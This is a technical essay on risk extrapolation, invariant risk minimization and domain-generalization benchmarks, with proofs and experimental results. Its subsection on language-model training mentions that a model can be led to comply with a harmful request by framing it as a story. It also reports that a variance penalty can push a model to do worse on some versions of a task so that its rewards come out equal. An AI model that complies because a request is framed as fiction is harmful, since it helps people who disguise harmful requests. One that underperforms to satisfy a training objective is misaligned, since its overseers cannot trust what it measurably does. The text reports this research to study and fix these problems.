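The last row of the table shows an attempt to account for noisier labels in some environments by subtracting a baseline from each risk before comparing them. The paper used the variance of the label, $\mathrm{Var}(Y_e)$, which earlier work had used to maximise the share of variance explained in the worst environment. Subtracting this baseline failed under varying label noise and also ruined the results in the case that had worked without it.

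The paper doesn't explain why, but the reason follows from the three-variable model. The variance of the label is $w^2\sigma_1^2+\sigma_Y^2$, which includes variation from the cause as well as noise. The causal predictor has risk $\sigma_Y^2$, so subtracting the label variance as a baseline leaves $-w^2\sigma_1^2$. This is equal across environments only if $\sigma_1^2$ is. In the example that Arjovsky and colleagues extended for these simulations, the variance of $X_1$ changes together with that of the label noise, so requiring the adjusted risks to be equal rules out the causal predictor.

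With no weight on $X_2$, the adjusted risk is

$$\big((\alpha-w)^2-w^2\big)\sigma_1^2=\alpha(\alpha-2w)\,\sigma_1^2,$$

which stays constant only if $\alpha$ is 0 or $2w$. Either way the weight is wrong by $w$, for a squared error of $w^2$. If the true weights had a variance of about one, this predicts errors near 1 on the causes, which is fairly close to the 0.82 and 0.77 in the table.

The anti-causal predictor gives the causes no weight, so by the same measure its error on them should also be near 1. In the table, however, plain risk extrapolation had an error of only 0.039 on the causes. The derivation explains why equalising risks shifts weight onto the effects, but the fitted models were evidently not just the anti-causal predictor.

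Subtracting $\sigma_Y^2$ alone would bring the causal predictor to zero in every environment. Estimating $\sigma_Y^2$, however, requires knowing the causal predictor already.

### IRM compares optimal rules instead of risks

IRM tolerates label noise that varies across environments because it checks whether the same rule is best in every environment, not how well that rule does. For squared error, this means finding a representation $\Phi(X)$ of the inputs such that the average label given $\Phi(X)$ is the same in every environment.

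Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with $w=v=1$ and $\sigma_2^2=1$, where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ are both 10 in one environment and both 20 in the other. Regression on $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. Regression on both inputs gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. IRM therefore keeps $X_1$ and drops $X_2$. Equalising risks instead favours the prediction $\hat Y=X_2$, whose risk is 1 in both environments, while the causal predictor has risks of 10 and 20.

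Optimality is hard to check exactly for a neural network, so the practical version, IRMv1, uses a simpler test. It multiplies the prediction by a number, initially 1, and penalises any environment in which changing that number would lower the risk. With squared error, the penalty is zero when the prediction is uncorrelated with its error. The causal predictor's error is the label noise, which is independent of $X_1$ whatever the noise variance, so its penalty is zero. The anti-causal predictor's error comes from $N_2$, which is also part of its prediction, so it is penalised.

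Because IRM ignores risk levels, it doesn't help under pure covariate shift either. If $P(Y\mid X)$ is fixed, the inputs themselves already satisfy IRM's condition, so it gives no reason to choose a different model from ERM. IRM also doesn't help when the model is too simple for the task. In another example from Arjovsky and colleagues, $Y=X^2$ and $X$ is normally distributed around zero with a different variance in each environment. The only linear rule that satisfies IRM always predicts zero, even though $X$ is the sole cause of $Y$.

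Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the simpler test can also accept the wrong model. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for color. The shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time. The color disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. Exact IRM uses only the shape and has a test loss of 0.18. The version with the simpler test has a loss of 0.38, worse than ERM's 0.28. The simpler test amounts to a quadratic equation for each environment, and some solutions to these equations still depend on the color. Adding more training environments does not help as long as the color disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each.

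On this problem, requiring exactly equal risks selects the right predictor. The label noise given the shape is constant, so the shape-only predictor has a loss of 0.18 in every environment, and no other predictor with equal losses does as well. Kamath and colleagues also construct a case in which even exact IRM fails. Two predictors are both invariant in IRM's sense, but one has a constant loss of 0.47 and the other's loss varies. If the varying loss is lower in the training environments, IRM selects that predictor, although its worst-case loss is higher. Requiring equal risks would favour the predictor with constant loss.

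Exact invariance is also fragile when data are finite. Kamath and colleagues shifted the probabilities in three two-bit environments by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error. When applied as a strict constraint, the version with the simpler test then returned the predictor that always outputs zero. A moderate penalty is less fragile, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to set its weight.

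### When there are too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, raise an objection that applies to both IRM and V-REx. In their model, the label is 1 or −1 and the features are normally distributed around means that depend on it. The stable features have the same link to the label in every environment, while the link changes between environments for the $d_e$ "environmental" features. When the observed inputs are a linear function of all these features, IRM needs more than $d_e$ training environments to find the best predictor that uses only the stable ones.

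An example with two environments and two environmental features shows why. Let both features have variance 1. Their means are $2y$ and $y$ in the first environment and $y$ and $2y$ in the second, where $y$ is the label. Each feature on its own is unstable, but their sum has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both environments. A classifier that uses the sum can be optimal and have the same risk in both environments, so it passes both tests, and adding the sum to the stable features lowers the risk. If both means change sign in a third environment, the sum points to the wrong label. In general, each training environment adds one equation that such a combination must satisfy. A solution exists if the means are linearly independent and there are no more environments than environmental features.

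Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the corresponding result for V-REx. When the environmental features have the same variance in every environment, a predictor that uses them achieves a lower objective than the best stable predictor, whatever the penalty weight. They also show that a predictor using *only* environmental features can do so if those features are informative enough. Theorem 1 avoids this problem by requiring three interventions per input, so there are always more environments than unstable features.

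With non-linear models the difficulty is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the best stable one near the training environments and like ERM everywhere else. The two kinds of behaviour differ on at most a fraction

$$p=\exp\!\big(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

of the training distribution, where $\epsilon>1$ sets how large the regions around the training environments are. With $d_e=100$ and $\epsilon=2$, $p$ is about 0.000004. The variance of the error rates is at most $p^2/4$, so the V-REx penalty can hardly register the difference. In an environment far enough from the training ones, the predictor almost always behaves like ERM, and if the unstable correlations reverse strongly enough it is wrong on nearly every example.

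This existence proof shows that a predictor can have a tiny penalty and still be unstable. It does not show that gradient descent finds such a predictor, but Rosenfeld and colleagues give a reason to worry that it might, since the fake predictor often has a lower training objective than the real one.

### When two environments suffice

The number of environments matters less when they differ in a more restricted way. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, study linear models with *additive interventions*, in which each environment adds its own random disturbance to the inputs but leaves the coefficients alone. In the three-variable model, this amounts to changing $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. If they rise by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ from one environment to the next, the risk rises by

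$$(\alpha-w+wv\beta)^2\Delta_1+\beta^2\Delta_2.$$

When both increases are positive, this is zero only at $\beta=0$ and $\alpha=w$. Equating the two risks therefore determines both weights. But in the example with two unstable features, the coefficients themselves changed between environments, and the changes could cancel.

Wang and colleagues give a nearly necessary and sufficient condition for the invariant predictor to be unique, and hence causal. When it holds, two environments can be enough for any number of inputs, even with hidden variables that affect both inputs and label. Their method, NegDRO, minimises the worst weighted sum of risks with negative weights allowed, as MM-REx does. They also show that, although the problem is non-convex, any point a gradient method converges to in this setting is a global optimum and recovers the causal model. Two earlier methods that search through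 subsets of inputs took over half an hour with only 25 inputs.

These guarantees do not hold for causal models in general. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) notes that equal risk at the causal coefficients is a property of the special linear model with additive shifts. In the paper's wider class of models, the causal predictor's errors keep the same mean and average product with each input, but its risk can change.

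A method that uses more than the risks may still be able to find the causes in a non-linear model from a few environments. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that a base environment and two auxiliary ones can identify the entire causal graph for a broad class of non-linear mechanisms, provided that every variable's distribution varies enough between them. The proof uses differences between the environments' full probability densities, whereas risk extrapolation reduces each environment to one number per model.

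## How has risk extrapolation performed in experiments?

The theorems on causal predictors assume carefully chosen interventions and constant label noise. Experiments can test whether the penalties still help when these conditions hold only roughly. The clearest successes of risk extrapolation come from one artificial image problem, and these results depend heavily on how researchers choose the training settings.

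### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues made Colored MNIST from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that classifies every digit correctly by shape is right 75% of the time. Each digit is also red or green. Color agrees with the label for 80% of digits in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment, the same proportions as in the cows and camels example. A rule that uses only color therefore scores 85% on average in training and 10% in the test.

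*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports these accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Oracle trained on grayscale digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |

ERM and group DRO do far worse than random guessing, while the other three methods come within seven points of the oracle, which has no access to color. The order of those three means little because the margins of error on their test scores range from 0.9 to 2.5 points. ERM and group DRO also score above 85% in training. No rule based on shape and color can score that high on these data, so both networks must have memorized some examples.

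However, these results depend on settings that researchers had tuned on the test set. Krueger and colleagues reused every setting from Arjovsky and colleagues and changed only the penalty. The experiment shows that V-REx can learn to ignore color under suitable settings, but not that anyone could find those settings without labels from the test environment.

### Adding covariate shift

Krueger and colleagues expected V-REx to beat IRM when the inputs also shifted, so they made three variants of Colored MNIST. In each, a number $p$ controls how unevenly a feature is distributed across the training environments, and at $p=0$ the environments have no values of that feature in common. In the first variant, $p$ is the share of digits from 0 to 4, which also changes how common each label is. The second drops the digits 0 and 5 and makes $p$ the share of 1, 2, 6 and 7. In the third, red and green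 each come in two versions, and $p$ is the share of the first version. As in the original dataset, the link between color and label differs between environments.

With the inherited settings, V-REx had significantly higher accuracy than IRM on all three variants. To check whether those settings just happened to suit V-REx, the researchers also ran a random search. For each value of $p$, they tried 340 combinations of network width, learning rate, training length, weight regularisation, penalty weight and when the penalty rises, and counted how often each method beat 50% accuracy on the test environment. Under strong imbalance, IRM never did, while V-REx did in 4.4% of trials for the first variant and 23.7% for the second, both at $p=0.1$, and in 2.0% for the third at $p=0.2$.

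The advantage over IRM is probably real, but 2.0% of 340 is only about seven settings, and doing better than chance is a low standard. At high values of $p$, the ranking reversed. More of the risk extrapolation runs there ended in a degenerate rule such as "not color", which scores better in the test environment than in training. The researchers didn't count those runs as successes.

### Choosing settings without the test environment

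*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a method for unseen environments is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings. It introduced DomainBed, a test suite with seven datasets, and compared nine algorithms under three selection rules. A carefully implemented ERM matched the best of them. The paper's later version covers fourteen algorithms.

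DomainBed leaves out each environment in turn, trains on the others and averages the test accuracies. Under the most common selection rule, the researcher sets aside some data from the training environments and keeps the settings with the highest accuracy on those data. The "oracle" rule uses data from the test environment instead. Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx under the first rule on the four cheapest datasets and took the other scores from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz:

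| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

V-REx's accuracy is within one percentage point of ERM's on VLCS, PACS and OfficeHome. VLCS combines four photo collections, PACS has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, and OfficeHome has 65 classes in four styles.

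The selection rule can explain why the methods tie on Colored MNIST when the earlier gap was more than 50 points. Suppose the search produces two networks, one that relies on color and one that ignores it. On held-out training data, the first scores about 85% and the second at most 75%. The rule selects the first, which fails in the test environment. A larger penalty weight makes this worse for V-REx, because the penalty works by lowering training accuracy.

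The scores behind the average of 52 also vary widely across test environments. When the test environment is the one with 80% agreement, the training environments have 90% and 10%. Pooled, color agrees with the label only half the time, so even ERM has to learn shape. The same is roughly true when the 90% environment is left out. The third split is the only one in which color predicts the label in training but usually disagrees with it in the test. Two scores of 75% and one of 10% average 53.3%, close to the figures in the table. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports this pattern across its baseline methods. Adding an environment with 70% agreement left the worst case far below the median. Adding one in which color mostly disagreed with the label brought the two much closer together, which the training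 objectives alone had failed to do.

Selection had a smaller effect on VLCS. In an earlier experiment, Krueger and colleagues chose the settings by test performance on VLCS, and V-REx beat ERM by 1.7 points. With the same settings and no further tuning, it beat ERM by 0.5 points on PACS. In DomainBed, V-REx's lead was 0.5 points on VLCS and 0.1 on PACS.

### When the penalty has to rise

V-REx and IRM are also sensitive to when the penalty takes effect. Krueger and colleagues got the best results on Colored MNIST by training with a small penalty for about 100 passes through the data and then sharply raising its relative weight. A strong penalty early in training hinders learning, because a network that has found no useful features can equalise its risks most easily by giving every input the same answer, and the penalty then keeps it doing so.

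A penalty introduced late in training has little effect, because memorization has already brought the risk near zero in every environment, as it did with group DRO on Waterbirds. For example, with two environments and a penalty weight of 10,000, risks that differ by 0.1 have a variance of 0.0025, so the penalty is 25. If memorization shrinks the difference to 0.001, the penalty falls to 0.0025, although the network may rely on color as much as before. On Colored MNIST, plain ERM brought the V-REx and IRM penalties close to zero when trained for long enough, even though neither was part of its objective.

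The best time to raise the penalty was after the network had learned predictive features and before it began to memorise. This suggests that the timing can be chosen without test data, by raising the penalty when accuracy on the training examples starts to diverge from accuracy on held-out examples from the same environments. Krueger and colleagues got the idea from Colored MNIST runs, and they say it needs testing on another task. The rule sets only the timing, so the penalty weight must still be chosen another way.

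### Robots, companies and materials

The control experiments come closer to a fair selection procedure. Krueger and colleagues used simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of standard movement tasks. The agent received a noisy version of the robot's state and a noise-free copy of one or two of the state's components, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 3 in the test environment. Because the copy had no noise, it predicted future rewards in training better than the noisy state did, but its scale changed between environments. The penalty applied to a part of the network that predicted the next three rewards.

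The researchers tuned the penalty on a task in which the agent swings up a pole on a cart, then used the same settings for a walking robot and for a finger that spins an object. Over ten runs on each, V-REx did better than IRM and ERM. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that V-REx can help without tuning on the task itself. But the researchers designed the spurious feature, and the test factor of 3 is only modestly larger than the training factors of 1 and 2.

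The gain disappears with natural environments. In a test on company finances, each year from 2014 to 2018 was one environment, and the model used 37 published indicators to predict whether a company's value would rise the following year. Each run used three years for training, one for deciding when to stop training and one for testing, which gives 20 arrangements. Average accuracy was 55.5% for V-REx, 55.3% for IRM and 54.6% for ERM, with error margins of about five points. V-REx and IRM differed substantially from ERM on individual arrangements, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

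An independent group got a more favourable result with numerical predictions. In *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) turned handwritten characters into blocks of material in which the character is stiffer than its surroundings. The model predicts how much energy a block stores when stretched. In training, the character was up to 100 or 90 times as stiff as the background. At 75 or 50 times, it still barely deforms, so the inputs change but the stored energy hardly does. At 25 or 10 times, the character deforms too, and the relation the model learned starts to become less accurate. A third test used biased sampling to make a block's total stiffness a misleading guide to its energy. Yuan and colleagues compared ERM with risk extrapolation, IRM and a method that aligns gradients across environments. All three alternatives did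 better than ERM in most cases, but the group still concluded that mechanics needs more robust methods.

### Where V-REx stands on later benchmarks

Later image benchmarks have given similar results. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compared IRM with ERM using a frozen backbone, which kept the main part of the network fixed so that any differences had to come from the training objective. IRM scored 62.2% on PACS, 74.5% on VLCS and 56.1% on OfficeHome, compared with 62.2%, 74.3% and 56.5% for ERM. The paper's own method improved on the baselines by two to four points, so some improvement over IRM was possible.

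The choice of network matters far more than the choice between these objectives. In the early experiment by Krueger and colleagues, which used an older network, AlexNet, ERM scored 70.6% on PACS. It scored 85.7% in DomainBed and 62.2% with the frozen backbone. V-REx was within half a point of ERM with AlexNet and in DomainBed, and IRM equalled ERM with the frozen backbone.

Some recently published V-REx scores repeat older ones. The figures in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), 84.9% on PACS and 78.3% on VLCS, match those in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), including the score for each environment. Such tables usually copy their baselines from earlier work, so a newly published score is not necessarily a new test of V-REx. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed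 with showing that earlier gains in the field came largely from inconsistent evaluation. *Understanding Domain Generalization* also finds no clear evidence that specialised algorithms beat ERM on standard benchmarks, although they help in its synthetic experiments with label noise.

### Do the benchmarks test for spurious features?

A tie with ERM counts against V-REx only if the benchmark contains the problem that V-REx is meant to solve. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates two kinds of shift. In diversity shift, the test environment contains features absent from the training data, such as the lines of a sketch. In correlation shift, the relation between a training feature and the label changes, as it does for color in Colored MNIST. The paper recommends testing on both, because the best way to handle each may differ. For V-REx, a new drawing style is like the snowy country, because the training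 risks do not determine how a model will handle it.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case against the benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* "Accuracy on the line" means that, across many models, higher accuracy on data like the training data goes with higher accuracy on shifted data. If a benchmark penalizes reliance on spurious features, the models that exploited them best in training should do worse on the test. The researchers derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose this reliance and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. They find that most leading datasets still show the pattern, which suggests that those datasets are poorly suited to measuring robustness to spurious features.

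Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the practical stakes with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well on similar images but miss untreated patients. According to the article, the audited datasets come from DomainBed and WILDS, another widely used suite.

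Averages can also hide these failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They found coherent groups of examples, sometimes more than half of the test set, that reversed the usual pattern: higher accuracy on familiar data predicted lower accuracy on the group. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can also be enough to make the correlation negative.

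Pretraining is another complication. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that networks pretrained on labeled images may already have information about the supposedly unseen environment. It recommends using self-supervised pretraining or training from scratch, and evaluating on several test environments.

These criticisms make the ties on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome less informative, but the ties still aren't successes. The criticisms also don't explain the tie on Colored MNIST, where the spurious feature is there by design. The problem there was model selection, and the work on accuracy on the line suggests that this difficulty is general. Ordinary selection works when higher accuracy on held-out training data predicts higher test accuracy, and ERM is then hard to beat. V-REx can help when higher held-out accuracy instead predicts lower test accuracy,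 but in that case ordinary selection favours the settings that switch V-REx off.

### Variance penalties in language-model training

The same idea has been applied to language models. A model may refuse a harmful request in plain wording but comply when the user presents it as part of a story. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) treat each way of presenting a request as an environment and the negative of its reward as the risk. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open-weight model, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to each prompt against one another. Some versions of a task were multiple-choice questions that a program could grade, while others were open-ended questions whose answers another language model judged during training.

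The main measure counts a task as solved only if the model handles every version of it. Adding the V-REx penalty lowered this score from 71.15% to 35.40% on safety tasks and from 34.31% to 7.15% on moral reasoning. In mathematics, where a program can check most answers, the score fell only from 64.60% to 60.71%. On safety prompts built by a different procedure, it fell from 13.73% to 8.82%.

Wang and colleagues blame the symmetry of the penalty, because the model can close the gap by getting worse at multiple-choice versions instead of better at open-ended ones. The smaller loss in mathematics fits this explanation. The experiment is evidence against a plain variance penalty with this kind of reward, but weaker evidence about what a well-chosen weight would do, since the weight determines how strongly the penalty pushes in the wrong direction.

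The remedy is to treat the score on the checkable version as a fixed target and move only the scores on the open-ended versions towards it. The safety score then rose to 84.62%, and to 60.78% on the prompts from the other procedure. The aim is still equal risks, but someone must specify in advance which environment to trust, which V-REx does not require.

Two other methods penalise variance, but neither compares risks across environments, so their results are weak evidence about V-REx. *RVPO* (2026) penalises disagreement between several reward objectives, such as clinical accuracy and correct structure, so that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Its results on medical questions rose and fell as the penalty weight changed, though some of that may be noise because each weight had only one training run. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), the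 variance is the uncertainty in a reward model's estimates, and fine-tuning that accounts for it lowered the estimated risk compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

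## Is extrapolating beyond the training environments provably harder than interpolating?

So many ties with ERM raise the question of whether any method could reliably beat it. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) address this question in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*. They define interpolation as mixtures of the training environments, as in group DRO, and extrapolation as weighted sums in which some weights are negative, as in MM-REx. They prove that extrapolation is computationally harder, and that ERM or a noisy version of it learns at the best possible rate in both settings. However, the hardness comes mostly from weighted sums that match no real environment.

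### A single round

In the usual setup, the learner picks one model, which is then evaluated on the worst member of the uncertainty set. Under both group DRO and MM-REx, the worst case is one of only $m$ candidates, one for each training environment. For $m=2$ and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, group DRO minimises the larger of $R_1$ and $R_2$, while MM-REx minimises the larger of $2R_1-R_2$ and $2R_2-R_1$.

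Rosenfeld and colleagues doubt that a single round can capture why extrapolation should be harder, because both lists are finite and the worst case is easy to find either way. (Minimising it can still be hard, as the stable-set construction below shows.) They therefore study a game with many rounds, which also lets them ask how fast a learner improves as it meets more environments.

### The repeated game

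The learner plays against an adversary, an imaginary opponent who controls the environments. Each of the $T$ rounds has three steps:

1. The learner picks parameters $\theta_t$.
2. The adversary picks weights $\lambda_t$ on the environments, within the allowed limits.
3. The learner incurs the loss $f_t(\theta_t)=\sum_e\lambda_{t,e}R_e(\theta_t)$, sees the function $f_t$, and may choose new parameters for the next round.

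Each risk $R_e$ is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upward everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola. The learner's score is its *cumulative regret*,

$$\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta_t)-\min_\theta\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta),$$

which is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight.

Cumulative regret differs from regret on one distribution. Suppose two environments have risks $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$, and the adversary alternates between them for ten rounds. A learner that always plays $\theta=1/2$ loses 0.25 per round. No fixed model does better over the ten rounds, so its cumulative regret is zero. But its regret on each round's distribution is 0.25, because some model has zero loss there. A learner that guessed the alternation and switched to the zero-loss model each round would have a cumulative regret of −2.5.

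Comparing the learner with a fixed model gives it a reason to adapt. If only total loss counted, the learner could do no better in the worst case than to repeat the single-round solution, and the adversary would choose the same worst environment each time. Under cumulative regret, a learner that keeps meeting one environment has to start fitting it. The aim is *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

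### Mixtures: no learner has a better rate than ERM

Take the same two risks. A mixture with weight $c$ on the second environment has risk $(\theta-c)^2$ plus a constant, so the adversary in effect names a target $c$ between 0 and 1. ERM minimises the total loss over the rounds so far, which here means playing the average of the past targets. If that average is $b$ and the target in round $t$ is $c$, ERM's cumulative regret rises by exactly $(c-b)^2/t$. The distance between $b$ and $c$ is at most 1, so after $T$ rounds the regret is at most

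$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1T\approx\log T+0.58,$$

or about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds. The adversary can always name a target at least 1/2 away from the average, which forces at least a quarter of this.

Researchers in online learning call this strategy follow-the-leader and already knew that it keeps regret to order $\log T$ against any strongly convex losses with bounded slopes. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no better rate is possible even against an adversary who can only mix a few known risks, provided that the adversary can always choose a mixture whose slope at the learner's parameters is at least some $g>0$.

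Their proof considers how far the learner plays from the current leader, the model with the lowest total loss so far. If the learner plays far away, the adversary repeats the average of all past rounds. The leader is the best model on that average, and the learner's excess loss grows with its distance from the leader. If the learner stays close, the adversary picks a mixture with a steep slope, which shifts the best model in hindsight. Either way, the regret rises by order $1/t$ in round $t$, which adds up to order $\log T$ over $T$ rounds.

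The lower bound grows with $g^2$, so it is small when similar models are best in each environment, and zero when one model is best in all of them. It doesn't depend directly on the number of environments.

### Negative weights against an adversary who reacts

Once weights may be negative, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret against an adversary who sees each choice before answering it. The proof needs only two environments. With $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, their risks are

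$$R_1=\theta^2,\qquad R_2=\theta^4+\tfrac12\theta^2.$$

Both are strongly convex, but the weights 2 and −1 give

$$2R_1-R_2=\tfrac32\theta^2-\theta^4,$$

which falls without limit as $\theta$ moves away from zero. The adversary plays this sum whenever the learner picks $|\theta|<1$, where it is never negative. Whenever the learner picks $|\theta|\ge1$, the adversary plays $R_1$, and the learner loses at least 1.

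If the adversary played $R_1$ in at least half of the $T$ rounds, the learner has lost at least $T/2$, while $\theta=0$ would have lost nothing. Otherwise the adversary played $2R_1-R_2$ in more than half of them. The model $\theta=2$ would then have had risk $-10$ in each of those rounds and 4 in each of the others, for a total below $-3T$, while the learner's total is at least zero. In both cases the regret is at least $T/2$. Knowing both risks from the start doesn't help the learner, because the adversary always moves second.

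### An adversary who commits in advance

A weaker adversary has to choose the whole sequence of weights before the first round. The learner can then protect itself by randomising, but the computation may be intractable.

The proof uses *stable sets*. A stable set in a graph is a set of vertices no two of which share an edge, and finding the size $\gamma$ of the largest one is NP-hard, even to within a factor of two. Motzkin and Straus showed in 1965 that

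$$\frac1\gamma=\min_\theta\ \theta^\top(I+A)\theta,$$

where $\theta$ ranges over non-negative weights on the vertices that sum to one, and the matrix $A$ has a 1 for each pair of vertices that share an edge. For three vertices in a row, the largest stable set consists of the two ends. Weights of 1/2 on each end give $1/4+1/4=1/2$, which is $1/\gamma$. Equal weights on all three give 7/9, because the two edges add to the total.

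This function is generally not convex, but negative weights can produce it from two strongly convex risks. For a graph with $n$ vertices and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, let

$$R_1=\tfrac12\,\theta^\top(nI+A)\theta,\qquad R_2=(n-1)\,\theta^\top\theta.$$

Then $2R_1-R_2=\theta^\top(I+A)\theta$, and the adversary plays this combination in every round. A learner whose average regret fell below $1/n$ would have an average loss between $1/\gamma$ and $2/\gamma$, which determines $\gamma$ to within a factor of two. So if a polynomial-time learner could achieve this regret within a polynomial number of rounds, P would equal NP.

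The adversary makes the same move every round, so the learner's only difficulty is minimising one known function, and a single round can be as hard as the repeated game. If we add label noise to the first environment until $R_1$ exceeds $R_2$ for every $\theta$ (raising $R_1$ by $n-1$ is enough), the MM-REx objective is $2R_1-R_2$, which is the stable-set function plus a constant. Minimising it exactly is therefore NP-hard, even though each training risk is easy to minimise.

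Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the computational gap as exponential, which is more than they prove. NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms if P ≠ NP, but many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. Researchers usually ruled those out by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this hypothesis with algorithms that run in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. The NP-hardness proof never used it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that many lower bounds survive in a slightly weaker form under an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. For finding the largest stable set exactly, that conjecture still rules out time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for every $\varepsilon>0$.

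### The cost in rounds

Even with unlimited computing power, negative weights raise the best achievable regret from order $\log T$ to order $\sqrt T$. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by a reduction from prediction with expert advice, in which a learner combines several forecasts and tries to match the best forecaster. Their construction lets one risk change from round to round along with the forecasts, but three fixed environments are enough to show the idea. Let $\theta$ lie between 0 and 1, with

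$$R_1=\tfrac12(\theta+\theta^2),\qquad R_2=\tfrac12(1-\theta+\theta^2),\qquad R_3=\theta^2.$$

Subtracting $R_3$ removes the curvature, leaving $2R_1-R_3=\theta$ and $2R_2-R_3=1-\theta$. Suppose the adversary picks one of these two losses each round, using $T$ fair coin tosses made in advance. Every $\theta$ has an expected loss of 1/2 per round, so no learner can expect to lose less than $T/2$. But one side usually comes up more often by luck, and in hindsight the better of $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$ loses about $0.4\sqrt T$ less than $T/2$ on average. Over 10,000 rounds that is a regret of about 40, whereas $\log T$ is about 9.

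Suggala and Netrapalli had already shown that a learner can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ by adding a random linear function of the parameters to the total loss before minimising it. This noisy form of ERM needs an optimisation oracle, a procedure that approximately minimises any non-convex function. The stable-set proof shows that no such procedure can run in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The noise is essential, although Rosenfeld and colleagues at one point call ERM itself minimax-optimal for extrapolation. In the three-environment example, suppose the adversary first plays the loss $\tfrac12\theta+\tfrac14$ (from weights 1.5, 0.5 and −1) and then alternates between $1-\theta$ and $\theta$. Plain ERM chooses $\theta=0$ before each round with loss $1-\theta$ and $\theta=1$ before each round with loss $\theta$, so it loses 1 in every round after the first. Any fixed model loses about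 1/2 per round on average, so ERM's regret over $T$ rounds is about $T/2$. The adversary can plan this sequence in advance because plain ERM is predictable.

### How much of this carries over to practice?

The hardness results depend on weighted sums of environments that are not probability distributions. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a regression task with squared error can produce the risks $\theta^2$ and $\theta^4+\theta^2/2$. Weighting these risks by 2 and −1 gives the model $\theta=2$ a loss of −10, which is impossible in a real environment because squared error is never negative. The two environments in their task have no inputs in common, so the negative weight gives every input from the second a negative probability.

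More generally, suppose that the loss on each example is strongly convex in the parameters. The risk on any real distribution is an average of such losses, so it is also strongly convex, and ERM's $\log T$ guarantee still applies even if the distribution lies far outside the mixtures. In the cows and camels example, the weights 8 and −7 describe a country that could exist, and these proofs don't show that this kind of extrapolation is intractable. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their weights may give negative probabilities and conclude that reweighting environments may be the wrong model of extrapolation to new domains.

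For neural networks the comparison is less clear. Their risks are non-convex even when the mixture weights are positive, so the $\log T$ guarantee no longer applies to mixtures either. Worst-case hardness is also a poor guide to what training achieves. Finding the best parameters for even a small network is NP-hard in general, yet gradient descent often finds good ones. The theorems don't cover V-REx's variance penalty or show that V-REx must fail on natural data.

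ERM is also optimal only in a narrow sense. In the game, ERM receives full information about each new environment and retrains before the next one. A disastrous first round hardly affects the average over 1,000 rounds, but a hospital that installs a diagnostic model once, with no labels from its own patients, cares about the first round. The result is compatible with the ties on DomainBed, but I don't think it explains them, since no method there retrains on the test environment.

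### Other formal accounts of extrapolation

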